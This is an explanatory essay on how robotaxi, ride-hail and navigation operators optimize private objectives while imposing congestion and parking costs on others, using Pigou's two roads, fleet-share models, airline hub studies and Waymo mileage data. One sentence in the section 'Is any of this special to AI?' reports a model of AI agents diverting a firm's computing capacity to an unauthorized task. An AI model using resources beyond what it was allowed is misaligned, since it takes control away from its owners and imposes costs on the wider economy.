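# Fleet operators' private objectives and the social costs of optimizing AI systems

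## What an operator's objective leaves out

Fleet operators are firms whose software makes or recommends decisions for many vehicles, trips or rental units at once. They include robotaxi companies, ride-hailing platforms, navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze, and firms that recommend rents to landlords. An operator need not own what it directs. Each operator builds its system to improve a private objective, such as profit, riders' waiting time or a user's travel time. The resulting decisions can impose costs on people whom that objective leaves out, such as drivers stuck behind an empty car or residents of a street that an app has filled with traffic. Economists call these external costs, or negative externalities, and have studied them since at least 1920, when the English economist Arthur Pigou wrote about them.

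A robotaxi that has just dropped off a passenger on a busy street and has no new request can circle the block, park, drive empty to a district where the operator expects the next request (repositioning), or return to a depot to charge. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) models this decision for an electric fleet. The fleet manager in the model chooses the mix of serving, idling, repositioning and charging that maximizes expected profit, meaning revenue net of repositioning costs. Those costs discourage needless empty trips, but they include only what the operator pays. Travel times are fixed however many cars the fleet sends down a street, so the model leaves out delay to other drivers. This simplification is sensible for the paper's question, which is largely about batteries, and it isn't evidence of what any company's dispatch code contains. It does illustrate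 how easily an operator's objective can omit effects on other people.

A car that parks instead of circling delays nobody in traffic, but it takes up curb space and bothers the people who live there. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) reports that residents of Westchester, a Los Angeles neighborhood, complained that cars from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, kept parking on their blocks at all hours. A useful comparison of the options counts the costs to everyone affected.

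### The gap at the operator's chosen point

Let q be the number of miles the fleet circles empty in an hour. Write P(q) for the operator's profit, B(q) for the benefit users get beyond what they pay, and E(q) for the external cost. The operator maximizes P(q). Society as a whole would maximize

W(q) = P(q) + B(q) − E(q).

The operator stops at the point q\* where one more mile adds nothing to profit, so P′(q\*) = 0. At that same point, the effect of one more mile on society is

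W′(q\*) = B′(q\*) − E′(q\*).

E′ is the marginal external cost, the amount that one more mile, vehicle or trip adds to the costs of people the operator's objective leaves out. If fares already capture whatever riders gain from the extra mile, such as a slightly shorter wait, then B′(q\*) is zero and the whole gap is the marginal external cost. The last mile then imposes a cost of E′(q\*) on other people, even though it is worth nothing to the operator.

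If riders gain more from extra cars than they pay in fares, B′ is positive, and an operator's cars could in principle circle too little. When the operator is choosing a price rather than mileage, B′ is usually negative because a higher price hurts its own customers.

Invented figures can illustrate the gap. Suppose circling q miles earns the operator 4q − q²/2 dollars, every mile costs other people $1, and riders' extra benefit does not change. The operator drives 4 miles and earns $8. At 3 miles it would earn $7.50 and other people would save $1, which gives the best combined total. (Zero miles would be worse for society than 4.) Cutting from 4 miles to 3.9 costs the operator only half a cent and saves other people ten cents, because profit changes little near its peak while the external cost falls by $1 for every mile cut. An operator internalizes the cost when it counts that dollar as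 its own, whether because it bears the harm, pays a charge for it, or runs a system trained with that cost in its objective.

### Pigou's two roads

Traffic is a clear example of self-interested decisions producing a poor collective outcome, even without an operator. Drivers can take either of two roads from one town to another. One always takes 1 hour. The other is short but narrow, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it.

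Nobody has a reason to take the long road. As long as anyone is on it, the narrow road takes less than an hour, and that driver would do better by switching. So everyone ends up on the narrow road, x equals 1, and everyone takes an hour. This is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by switching route alone. (Game theorists also call it a Nash or Wardrop equilibrium.)

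Now suppose a planner could assign the routes. The average travel time is

(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers take an hour, the other half take 30 minutes, and the average is 0.75 hours. This is the system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total travel time for everyone. Nobody is worse off than before. But it doesn't hold by itself, since each driver on the long road could save almost half an hour by moving over.

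The two patterns differ because drivers look at their own travel time and ignore what they add to everyone else's. If a road takes t(x) hours at traffic level x, its users together spend x · t(x) hours on it. By the product rule, a little more traffic raises that total at the rate

t(x) + x t′(x).

The first term is the time the extra driver spends on the road. The second is the marginal external cost, because an extra driver adds t′(x) to the travel time of each of the x drivers already there. On the narrow road t(x) = x, so the social marginal cost is 2x. When everyone uses that road, one more driver spends an hour on it and adds another hour to the others' combined travel time. On the long road the marginal external cost is zero, so the social marginal cost is 1. Setting 2x equal to 1 again gives the system optimum, x = ½.

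The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at the user equilibrium to total travel time at the system optimum. Here it is 1 divided by ¾, or 4/3. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) proves that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if travel time on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, whatever the network's layout or number of drivers. That limit no longer holds when delays rise more steeply. Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, replaced the narrow road's travel time x with x raised to a power d. Selfish drivers still all take an hour. The best pattern moves a few of them to the long road, which makes the narrow one much faster, and as d grows the best average travel time falls toward zero. At d = 4 the price of anarchy is about 2.15.

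The textbook cites analyses of networks representing Istanbul and Chicago and puts the typical difference in total travel time between selfish and optimal routing at a few percent, which still adds up to many hours. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) offers one theoretical reason for the small difference by giving conditions under which the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. But these results come from models that hold the amount of traffic fixed and only rearrange it over routes, whereas a circling robotaxi adds traffic. In a town with just one road, nobody can gain from rerouting and the price of anarchy is exactly 1, yet every extra car adds x t′(x) to the others' total travel time. A small price of anarchy is therefore no reason to think that empty miles are harmless.

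### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, brought the economics of externalities into the debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. They argued that people often don't specify whose goals they mean. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of the wider society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A robotaxi that circles for exactly as long as maximizes its operator's profit is directly aligned, but whether it is socially aligned depends on how it affects other people, such as drivers held up behind it.

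One of their examples is a developer, Mark, whose recommendation model maximizes engagement on a social network but also increases political polarization. If Mark learns of this and carries on, it is a failure of social alignment. If he is dismayed, the same effect is a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the model was too narrow for his own purposes. The remedy for a fleet likewise depends on the operator's attitude. An operator that dislikes the side effect needs better engineering, while an indifferent one needs a reason to reduce it.

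Korinek and Balwit accept some externalities, for the same reason that the best amount of circling in the example above was 3 miles rather than zero. They also accept that some harms are legitimate. For example, society lets a company take customers from a rival by improving its software. They do count effects that work through market prices (pecuniary externalities), which become important once software sets rents.

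A harder problem is that "society's goals" may not exist in any complete form. People disagree, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule short of dictatorship can reliably combine their rankings into one consistent ranking that meets a few modest conditions. Korinek and Balwit therefore use only a partial ordering, in which a system is socially aligned if it does not contradict the rankings on which people broadly agree. Nearly everyone would agree that an empty car should not block an ambulance. People agree much less on whether a minute of a bus passenger's time is worth as much as a minute of a robotaxi passenger's, or on what a quiet street is worth. E(q) depends on all of these judgments, so somebody has to make them before anyone can charge for the cost or train a system on it.

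### Is any of this special to AI?

A skeptic could say that this is ordinary economics with a new example. Pigou wrote about human drivers, and taxi drivers cruised for fares long before taxis were automated. A study reported in *Why, Robot* (Smith, 2026) gives this view some support, finding that driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as normal taxis do. Economists also use familiar tools to study AI agents that disobey their owners. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models agents that divert a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorized task, which raises the chance of a loss to the whole economy. In that model, private investors may not account for all of that cost.

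The skeptic is right that a car without passengers delays the cars behind it in a queue by the same amount whether or not a person is driving. The expression t(x) + x t′(x) does not depend on who or what is driving. But software can change how large the total delay gets, how quickly it changes, and who can do something about it.

The clearest difference between robotaxi fleets and human-driven ones is who controls the cars. Uber and Lyft, as Afèche and colleagues point out, rely mainly on human drivers who decide for themselves whether to wait, reposition or leave the platform, while a robotaxi manager controls every vehicle's movements. If an operator's dispatch objective leaves out the delay to traffic behind its cars, the omission affects the whole fleet, whereas a taxi driver who ignores that delay affects only one cab. Central control also makes correction easier, because a regulator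 has one firm to charge or inspect instead of thousands of drivers. Korinek and Balwit make a similar point about lending, where bias was harder to establish in individual loan officers than it is in an algorithm. An operator with many cars on the same streets also delays some of its own, which gives it at least a partial reason to care about congestion.

Scale matters because rules often rest on an unspoken assumption that some activity is expensive. In Korinek and Balwit's example, when surveillance took a lot of labor, governments reserved it for high-value targets, so a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. Cheap AI surveillance made new limits necessary. Empty driving could likewise grow enough to need new limits once operators have no drivers to pay, although the study that Smith reported gives no sign of this so far. The totals are already large. *Waymo’s California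 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. On a street where delay grows at least in proportion to traffic, the marginal external cost x t′(x) rises with every car added, so doubling a fleet can more than double the harm.

An operator can change how every car behaves with one update, so if a city closes off one way of parking cheaply, the operator may find another within days. But software can also respond to charges that vary by street and by the quarter-hour, which most human drivers wouldn't bother to track.

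An operator's objective also leaves out correlation between cars, which tend to make the same choice at the same moment when they run the same software. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, described a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind one vehicle on Brannan Street in San Francisco, apparently because it had stopped in the lane and a double solid line kept them from passing. Among 23 human drivers, a few would probably have crossed the line illegally, which would have kept the queue short. This is one blogger's reading of one video, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it happens.

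Theorists have studied correlated decisions under the name of algorithmic monoculture, mostly with hiring in mind. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative each of them has, because their errors then coincide. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) surveys the work that followed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) gives a more reassuring result for firms that take turns hiring from one pool, each guided by a ranking it may share with others. It proves that firms that choose their rankings selfishly still reach at least half the best achievable welfare, provided each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026)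 doubt that a single algorithm makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere, but they think several equally good algorithms gather more information than one.

It's not obvious how much of this carries over to streets. In the hiring model, a firm that arrives late takes the next candidate on its list, whereas a car that arrives late lengthens the queue for everyone behind it. Even if the factor of two did apply to streets, it would mean a lot of traffic. The hiring results are a reason not to assume that shared software is a disaster, but they set no upper bound on the congestion it could cause.

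### Operators that own and operators that advise

Robotaxi operators typically own their vehicles, which makes fully centralized coordination possible, according to *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026). A navigation service can only recommend a route, which the driver can ignore. On Pigou's two roads, an app designed to reach the system optimum would have to persuade half its users to accept a trip twice as long as the other half's.

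Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, calculated how much an app could change average travel time if drivers accepted routes slightly slower than the fastest one. On a single pair of roads, a tolerance of 1% cuts the average travel time by only about 1%. With ten such pairs in a row, the app can ask each driver to take the long road just once, with different drivers doing so at different pairs. Every route is then only about 1% slower than the fastest available, and everyone's trip takes 9% less time than at the user equilibrium. For small tolerances ε, and travel times that are polynomials of degree d, the largest possible saving in any network is roughly √(dε). A careless or self-interested app could increase travel time by up to about the same amount. These are limits over all possible networks, not forecasts for a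 particular city.

There are three broad ways to correct an operator whose objective leaves people out. A charge makes the operator pay an amount meant to equal the marginal external cost, so that its profit calculation includes that cost. A constraint forbids or caps the conduct, however profitable it would have been. A changed objective gives the system something different to pursue or learn to maximize, for example by adding a penalty for delaying others to a learning system's reward (reward shaping).

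Korinek and Balwit discuss versions of all three corrections, and they prefer taxes to bans when there is too much of an activity but some of it is still worth having. On Pigou's roads, each correction can reach the same optimum: a toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time, a cap that admits half the drivers, or a dispatcher that minimizes total travel time and whose instructions drivers follow. The corrections require different things of the authority behind them. To set the toll, the authority has to know how much each car delays the others. To set the cap, it has to know the right number of cars. To change the objective, it needs either access to the operator's system or an operator willing to make the change.

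## How an operator's size changes the cost it imposes

A fleet operator with many cars on a road bears part of the delay it causes, because its cars slow one another. A larger operator should therefore take more of that delay into account. This holds on simple roads but can fail on a network, and economists who looked for the effect among airlines disagree about whether it exists.

### How much delay the operator counts

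Suppose that x cars use a road, that f of them belong to one fleet, and that the trip takes t(x). The fleet's cars together spend f · t(x) on the road. One more fleet car raises this total at the rate

t(x) + f t′(x),

where the second term is the delay to sister vehicles. For all drivers together the rate is t(x) + x t′(x), so the operator ignores

(x − f) t′(x),

which is the marginal external cost of a fleet car. An operator with a quarter of the traffic already counts a quarter of the delay, so the right charge for its cars is three quarters of what a lone driver should pay. An operator with the whole road to itself should pay nothing for congestion.

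How much of the delay an operator ignores depends on its fleet's share of all traffic on a particular road at a particular time. A company could run every robotaxi in a city and still supply only 3% of the cars on a given street, in which case it would ignore 97% of the delay its cars cause there.

The formula also assumes that the operator minimizes the total travel time of its own cars. A navigation service that gives each user the fastest route ignores the delay that each driver causes others, even if most drivers follow it, because drivers with good information would have chosen the same routes on their own. Battifarano and Qian (2023), in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, argue that a service such as Google Maps has a motive to minimize its users' average time instead. Some users would get slower routes on some days, but most would save time over many trips.

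An operator might also care about drivers outside its fleet, or want to hurt them. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (Jamróz and Kucharski, 2025) describes fleets by the weight they put on other drivers' travel time: zero for a selfish fleet, one for a social fleet, and minus one for a competitive fleet, which gains when others are slow. A competitive fleet with less than half the traffic on a road would count the delay its cars cause there as a net benefit.

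### One fleet on Pigou's roads

Now let one operator control a share s of the cars on Pigou's two roads, where the long road takes 1 hour and the narrow one x hours. The other drivers stay on the narrow road. If the operator sends f cars down the narrow road and the rest down the long one, its cars spend a total of

(s − f) · 1 + f · (1 − s + f)

hours travelling. This is lowest at f = s/2, so the operator sends half its cars each way. The narrow road then carries 1 − s/2 of all traffic, and the average travel time for everyone is

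(1 − s/2)² + s/2.

| Who controls the cars | Share of traffic on the narrow road | Fleet cars' average (hours) | Other drivers' average (hours) | Everyone's average (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses alone | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One fleet with 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Two fleets with 50% each | 0.67 | 0.78 | – | 0.78 |
| One fleet with 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |

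Cars outside the fleet gain the most: when the fleet has 40% of the cars, they save 12 minutes each, while fleet cars save 6 on average. Fleet cars on the long road save no time, and each could cut its trip by almost 12 minutes by switching roads, so an operator that only advises drivers may lose them.

Two operators with half the traffic each do slightly worse than a single operator, because each ignores the delay it causes to the other's cars. Each sends a third of all traffic down the narrow road, so that road carries two thirds of the traffic when one half would be best. With ten equal fleets, the average trip takes 0.92 hours, which is most of the way back to the average when drivers choose their own routes.

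A sole operator needs no toll here, and charging one would make the average trip longer. Under the half-hour toll that is right for lone drivers, the operator would send only a quarter of its cars down the narrow road, and the average trip would take 0.81 hours instead of 0.75.

Growth doesn't always benefit the operator. Suppose three fleets each have a third of the traffic, and everyone's trips average 0.81 hours. If two of them merge, the merged operator has more of its own vehicles to protect from delay, so it moves cars off the narrow road. The third operator responds by sending all of its cars onto it. The overall average falls to 0.78 hours, but the merged fleet's average rises to 0.83 while its rival's drops to 0.67.

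Catoni and Pallottino published paradoxes of this kind in 1991. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses built on them in a 2009 paper on oligopoly in networks, with freight companies as one application. They gave examples in which competitors that combine are worse off despite their greater market power. They also found that a few large competitors can use a network less efficiently than many small ones choosing alone, although this cannot happen when the competitors are identical. Their overall conclusion was fairly reassuring, because they found upper limits on the efficiency lost to such competition.

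### When a bigger fleet does not help

On Pigou's roads even a small fleet reduces congestion, because no other drivers are on the long road to take the space it frees. This changes if the narrow road takes 2x hours instead of x. Drivers choosing alone then split evenly, and both roads take an hour. If a small fleet moves cars to the long road, outsiders switch to the narrow one until it takes an hour again. The fleet can lower the average only if it has more than half of all the traffic, because then no outsiders remain on the long road to fill the gap. A fleet with three quarters of the traffic brings the average down to 0.91 hours.

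Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, studied networks with one origin and one destination. They proved that if a fleet uses only routes that drivers outside the fleet also use, the total traffic on every road is exactly what it would have been without coordination. The same is true for any smaller fleet. In one of their examples, with three parallel roads, the fleet had no effect until it made up about a quarter of the traffic. They also proved that on parallel roads, under some conditions on how delay grows with traffic, a larger fleet share never increases total travel time. It is still unknown whether this holds for every network with one origin and one destination.

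That claim is false when travelers don't all share the same origin and destination, as Battifarano and Qian proved with a small network that has two main roads. A trip on the first road costs 10 times the traffic on it, and a trip on the second costs 50 plus the traffic on it. 2.75 units of drivers have to use the first road, 13 units have to use the second, and one unit can use either. When everyone chooses alone, the drivers with a choice all take the first road, which is also the best pattern for society.

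An operator then takes control of all the cars that must use the first road, one of the 13 units that must use the second, and a twentieth of the drivers who can choose either road. It moves that twentieth to the second road. Their trips become much more costly, but the cost falls slightly for each of the operator's many cars on the first road. The move also slows the 12 units on the second road that the operator doesn't control, which it ignores. The fleet's total cost falls from 168 to 167.95, while the total for everyone rises from 959.63 to 959.70.

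That increase is less than a hundredth of one percent. The example proves that a fleet can make traffic worse by routing its cars for its own benefit, but it isn't evidence that the damage would be large in a real city. Battifarano and Qian take it as a warning about the early years of a service, when its share is small. Jamróz and Kucharski also cite earlier work in which fleets improved their own travel times and left human drivers worse off.

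Battifarano and Qian also calculated how large a selfish fleet must be to bring a whole network to the system optimum. On parallel roads, the fleet must include all of the traffic, unless drivers choosing alone already reach the optimum. Larger networks can need less. On a simplified network of Sioux Falls, a common test case in traffic research, 33% of vehicles were enough. On a much more detailed network of Pittsburgh, at most 83% were needed.

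These percentages describe fleets whose trips the researchers' algorithm picked to help most. A fleet of the same size serving other trips could do much less. On the Sioux Falls network, a fleet with 79% of the vehicles could serve the wrong trips and leave traffic exactly as it would be if all drivers chose their own routes. Adding trips to a fleet that has brought traffic to the optimum can also move traffic away from it. A regulator therefore can't tell from an operator's citywide share alone whether its routing helps.

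The cost an operator imposes depends on its objective as well as its size. A fleet that minimized everyone's travel time instead of its own would need to control only about 14% of vehicles in Sioux Falls and 31% in Pittsburgh. But in Sioux Falls, its own cars would take longer than if all drivers chose their own routes, so a private operator would probably want compensation.

All of these calculations treat traffic as a steady flow that crosses the network instantly. *Atomic Splittable Flow Over Time Games* (2020) instead models traffic that takes time to move and players who can react as conditions change. "Atomic splittable" is the standard term for games between fleets, in which each player controls a noticeable amount of traffic and can divide it among routes. Equilibria proved surprisingly hard to analyze once traffic took time to move. The percentages for Sioux Falls and Pittsburgh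 are therefore best read as properties of simplified models, not as forecasts.

### Do airlines count their own delays?

Airports are a good place to test the theory, because a single airline often operates a large share of the flights. Most US airports don't limit flights in advance to match runway capacity, so planes queue for the runway on the day. *Congesting the commons* gives an example from Newark in which Continental Airlines had scheduled 79% of the flights. Its planes delayed one another as well as other airlines' planes.

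Brueckner (2002), in *Airport congestion when carriers have market power*, applied the share formula to airports. In the model, an airline alone at an airport counts all the congestion it causes, while each competing airline counts only the congestion it imposes on itself. With four equal airlines, each should therefore pay three quarters of the delay cost of an extra flight. Brueckner also compared the 25 most congested US airports and found fewer delays at those dominated by fewer airlines, though he called this evidence rudimentary.

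Mayer and Sinai ran a much larger test in *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* (2003), using data on 66 million US flights between 1988 and 2000. Airlines can hide delays by padding their timetables, so Mayer and Sinai compared each flight's travel time with the fastest trip on the same route that month. The average flight took about 30 minutes longer.

The study measured concentration with an index that equals 1 when one airline operates all the flights at an airport. The index averaged 0.40 in the data, and an increase from 0.40 to 1 was associated with departure delays that were 3.8 minutes shorter. Some of that difference could reflect other differences between airports, such as runway capacity. When the study compared each airport with itself over time and separated hub airlines from the rest, the reduction was 1.1 to 1.6 minutes. This supports the theory,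 but the effect is small.

Mayer and Sinai found that hubs mattered more. An airline that adds one city to a hub already serving N cities creates 2N new connecting routes. To keep connections short, it schedules many flights close together and accepts the resulting queues. At the largest hubs, the hub airline's departing flights took 5.6 minutes longer than other airlines' flights from the same airport. The airline may have decided that the connections are worth the wait, so a long queue at its hub is weak evidence that it ignores its own delays.

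In *Internalization of congestion at US hub airports*, Ater (2012) found that busy periods lasted longer and had shorter delays where the hub airline had a larger share of flights. We would expect this if the airline spreads out its flights to avoid delaying its own planes.

Joseph Daniel's *Congestion Pricing and Capacity of Large Hub Airports* (1995) reached the opposite conclusion from data on Minneapolis-St. Paul. Daniel built a model of runway queues and tested several accounts of the dominant airline's behavior. In one, the airline schedules each flight as if it had no others. In another, it moves first and anticipates how smaller airlines will respond. Daniel argued that if the dominant airline cut flights at busy times, competitors would probably replace them with their own, so it had little reason to make the cuts.

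Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, extended the test to 27 major US airports. They estimated delays for every minute of peak travel days and separated the delay each plane imposed on its own airline from the delay it imposed on others. Their tests largely rejected the hypothesis that dominant airlines account for the delays they impose on themselves, and did not reject the alternative that these airlines ignore those delays.

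Some of the disagreement comes from method. Mayer and Sinai, as well as Ater, looked for patterns in delays, but other features of large hubs could also affect them. Daniel and Harback tested behavior more directly, but their results depend on their model of the queue and of when airlines would prefer to fly. The theories are easier to reconcile, because Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports*, derived both results from one model. If airlines take one another's schedules as given, a large airline accounts for the delays it causes its own flights and should pay a low toll. If a dominant airline expects many small competitors to fill any gap it leaves in the schedule, it should pay the full toll, as though each of its flights belonged to a separate company.

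After the Federal Aviation Administration persuaded United and American to cut flights at Chicago's O'Hare airport, smaller airlines added flights, according to Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion*. One airport doesn't settle the dispute, but the episode shows that competitors sometimes replace the flights a large airline cuts, which is the mechanism behind Daniel's argument. The same mechanism made the small fleet ineffective when outsiders could switch roads.

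The right toll depends on whether large airlines already count the delays they cause their own flights. ACCESS's *Airport Congestion Management* (2009) explains that if they do, a uniform toll makes them shrink too much at airports they dominate and puts too little pressure on small airlines. Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, estimated substantial gains from congestion pricing in either case, but warned that charging the full toll to airlines that already count their own delays would be a costly mistake. Tolls that fall with an airline's size also have a political problem. Morrison and Winston point out in *Another Look at Airport Congestion Pricing* that small operators would see it as blatantly unfair to pay more per flight than the dominant airline.

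A busy city street probably resembles Daniel's airport more than Brueckner's, because many other drivers are ready to use any space a fleet leaves. But the choice between the two tolls matters little while a fleet is small, since they differ by only 5% for an operator with 5% of a street's traffic.

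## How robotaxis and ride-hail cars come to drive empty

A fleet's share of the traffic on a street determines how much of the delay it ignores. How far its cars drive empty depends largely on the dispatch software that decides which car goes where. California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage in three periods. In Period 1, the car has no request and is waiting or repositioning. Period 2 is the drive to a confirmed pickup, and Period 3 is the trip from pickup to drop-off. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (2026) counts all miles in Periods 1 and 2 as empty.

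In Period 1, the system decides whether a car should stay put, which saves electricity and wear, or move, which may get it to its next rider sooner. Once a request arrives, the system can send the nearest idle car or one that is about to drop someone off near the rider. If every car is far away, it may be better to turn the rider down.

The car earns its fare in Period 3, and the trip's destination determines where it will next be empty. *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) models a vehicle that, on receiving an order, compares the fare plus the value of being at the destination with the value of staying empty where it is. A good fare to a quiet suburb can be a poor trip if the car has to drive back without a passenger. Travel times in the model rise with the number of cars on each road, empty or hired, and each vehicle does not account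 for the delay it adds, like the drivers on Pigou's roads.

### Why waits fall as more cars stand empty

A rider's wait depends mainly on the distance to the nearest idle car. If V idle cars are scattered at random over an area A, that distance averages about ½√(A/V), so four times as many idle cars halve it. Chen and Geroliminis (2026), in *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets*, use the same rule for the wait in minutes,

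w = β/√V,

where β is larger in places where cars take longer to reach riders. They set β at 30 for a congested city center. Going from 4 idle cars to 16 then cuts the wait from 15 minutes to 7.5, and halving it again takes another 48 cars.

Idle cars are therefore useful, but each one helps less than the last. They also leave fewer cars to carry people. If riders start D trips a minute and each trip takes T minutes, a fleet of N cars divides into

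N = V + wD + TD,

which are the idle cars, the cars driving to pickups and the cars with riders. With 100 cars and the 9-minute trips that Chen and Geroliminis assume for the center, the arithmetic works out as follows.

| Idle cars | Minutes to reach a rider | Cars driving to pickups | Cars carrying riders | Trips started per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.0 | 60 | 36 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 36 | 46 | 5.1 |
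| 46 | 4.4 | 18 | 36 | 4.0 |

The fleet serves the most riders with about 18 cars idle. With only 4 idle, most of its cars are on long drives to pickups, and it serves no more people than with 46 idle. In 2017 the economists Juan Camilo Castillo, Dan Knoepfle and Glen Weyl called this state a wild goose chase. It can start when demand surges and the dispatcher accepts every request. Nearby cars run out, so the system sends cars from farther away, which keeps them busy longer and leaves even fewer near the next rider. Human drivers earn less when they spend more time on unpaid pickups, so some may log off and make the shortage worse. Robotaxis don't log off, but their fleets can still get stuck with long pickups.

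Castillo and colleagues argued that higher prices at busy times can prevent the chase by limiting demand to what the fleet can serve while keeping enough cars idle. Refusing distant pickups also helps. Either way, more idle cars can mean fewer empty miles, provided that the idle cars park. In both the first and last rows of the table, 64 cars have no rider. All 64 add to traffic if the idle ones circle, but if the idle ones park, 60 empty cars are moving in the first row and 18 in the last.

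### Why rivals may hold too many empty cars

Competition splits the pool of idle cars. With β at 30, one company with 25 idle cars can reach a rider in 6 minutes. If there are two companies and each rider uses only one app, each company needs 25 idle cars to offer the same wait, so the city needs 50 instead of 25.

Each company also gains from taking its rival's customers. Gao and colleagues give an example formula for the chance that an empty car finds a rider on a given street. Suppose 10 orders an hour arise on the street, and one company sends 10 empty cars an hour along it. With the formula's friction parameter set to 1, the cars get about 6.3 of the orders. If a competitor sends 10 more cars an hour, the total rises to 7.9. The competitor gets half of these, about 3.9, but only 1.5 of its orders would otherwise have gone unserved. The other 2.4 would have gone to the first company.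 The competitor earns fares on all 3.9, so it may add cars that cost more than the extra service is worth.

Competing fleets are not necessarily too large overall, because a company that can't capture the full benefit of shorter waits in fares has a reason to hold too few cars. Chen and Geroliminis calculated what happens when two companies divide their cars between two regions, and found that evenly matched fleets served more riders in total than unequal ones. Their calculation fixes fleet sizes and leaves out operating costs, so it can't show whether competition leads to too many cars, but it does show why one company might care so much about another's position. In a market with 500 cars, a company with less than about 8% of them sent its whole fleet to the outer region to avoid the larger company.

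Some evidence suggests that splitting the market between companies adds empty miles. Millard-Ball, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Where Do Ridehail Drivers Go Between Paid Trips?* that Lyft drivers in San Francisco covered 0.8 miles between going out of service and their next ride, compared with 0.5 miles for Uber drivers. Uber had three quarters of the trips in the sample, and this scale probably helped its drivers find riders sooner.

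The number of idle cars also depends on who pays for their idle time. Charles Komanoff, a traffic analyst, wrote in a 2020 report for the New York City Council that ride-hail companies were "stockpiling" vehicles in gridlocked Manhattan. A platform that pays drivers only for rides can keep many of them waiting at little cost to itself. A robotaxi company has to buy the cars that stand idle, so it has a stronger reason to keep its fleet small.

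### Park, cruise or return to a depot

Street-hail taxis often circle because passengers have to see them. With an app, a parked car has about the same chance of getting a request as one going around the block. Cruising still makes sense for the operator if parking costs more than driving.

*The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) compared the costs for privately owned driverless cars that take people to downtown San Francisco. Owners who paid for parking there paid an average of $2.94 an hour. A driverless electric car could instead go home, find a free space farther out, or cruise. Cruising at 14 km/h, the typical speed on the area's main streets in the afternoon peak, would cost $1.98 an hour in electricity and wear. Cruising at 2 km/h would cost 48 cents an hour because the car would cover less distance.

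An empty car can therefore reduce the cost of waiting by driving in a traffic jam. Millard-Ball simulated cars that turned onto the slowest street at almost every intersection, avoiding only streets so jammed that they might not get out in time. The cars converged without communicating, and by the time there were 4,000 of them, less than 15% of the number parked downtown at the busiest time, their speed had fallen below 2 km/h. At the resulting cost, cruising was the cheapest option for 40% of trips. Another 39% already had free parking. The cheapest option was a free space on a more distant street for 13% and returning home for 8%.

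Cruising added only 2.7 km to each of those trips, while driving to free spaces elsewhere added 10.3 km. But the cruising cars brought streets nearly to a stop. Mileage can therefore be a poor guide to congestion, since a slow car may block a lane for an hour while adding few miles.

The simulation contained no other traffic, and Millard-Ball held parking prices fixed, although garages would probably change them after losing so many customers. Unlike a private car waiting for its owner to finish work, a robotaxi may get a request at any moment, and it would be slow to reach the rider if it were stuck in a jam it had helped create. Millard-Ball expected shared fleets to reduce the problem but not end it, because a fleet large enough for rush hour has spare cars at midday. An owner trying to cut costs would probably have them cruise or look for free parking.

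The choice depends heavily on how long the car expects to wait. At the end of 2025, according to Abdelhalim, Waymo's cars in California waited about 18 minutes between trips. On Millard-Ball's figures, parking for 18 minutes at the average downtown price costs 88 cents, while cruising for that long at 14 km/h costs 59 cents. The round trip from the Ferry Building downtown to a typical street with free two-hour parking costs $1.46, which is too much for such a short wait. A free space around the corner costs less than any of these. A round trip to a depot 10 km away costs $2.60, more than an hour's cruising, so an operator would send cars there mainly to charge or to wait through a long period of low demand.

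Robotaxis seem to park a lot. The campaign group Open Plans estimated in *NEW STUDY* (2026) that Waymo's cars in California spend 58% of their waiting time parked. *Where ridehail drivers go between trips*, an analysis of 5.3 million trips, found that human drivers in San Francisco spent only 14% of their time between rides parked, 23% cruising and 63% repositioning, excluding very short gaps. These figures don't suggest that robotaxis seek out traffic jams. But San Francisco has plenty of streets with two hours of free parking, and a fleet could behave differently in a city without them.

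### Waymo's first thousand days

The most complete public measurement of robotaxi mileage comes from Waymo's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo redacts much of what it files, but it discloses monthly figures for trips, passengers, and miles driven with and without a passenger. Abdelhalim added up the figures from August 2023, when Waymo began full-time commercial service in San Francisco, to December 2025. In those 29 months, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a passenger aboard.

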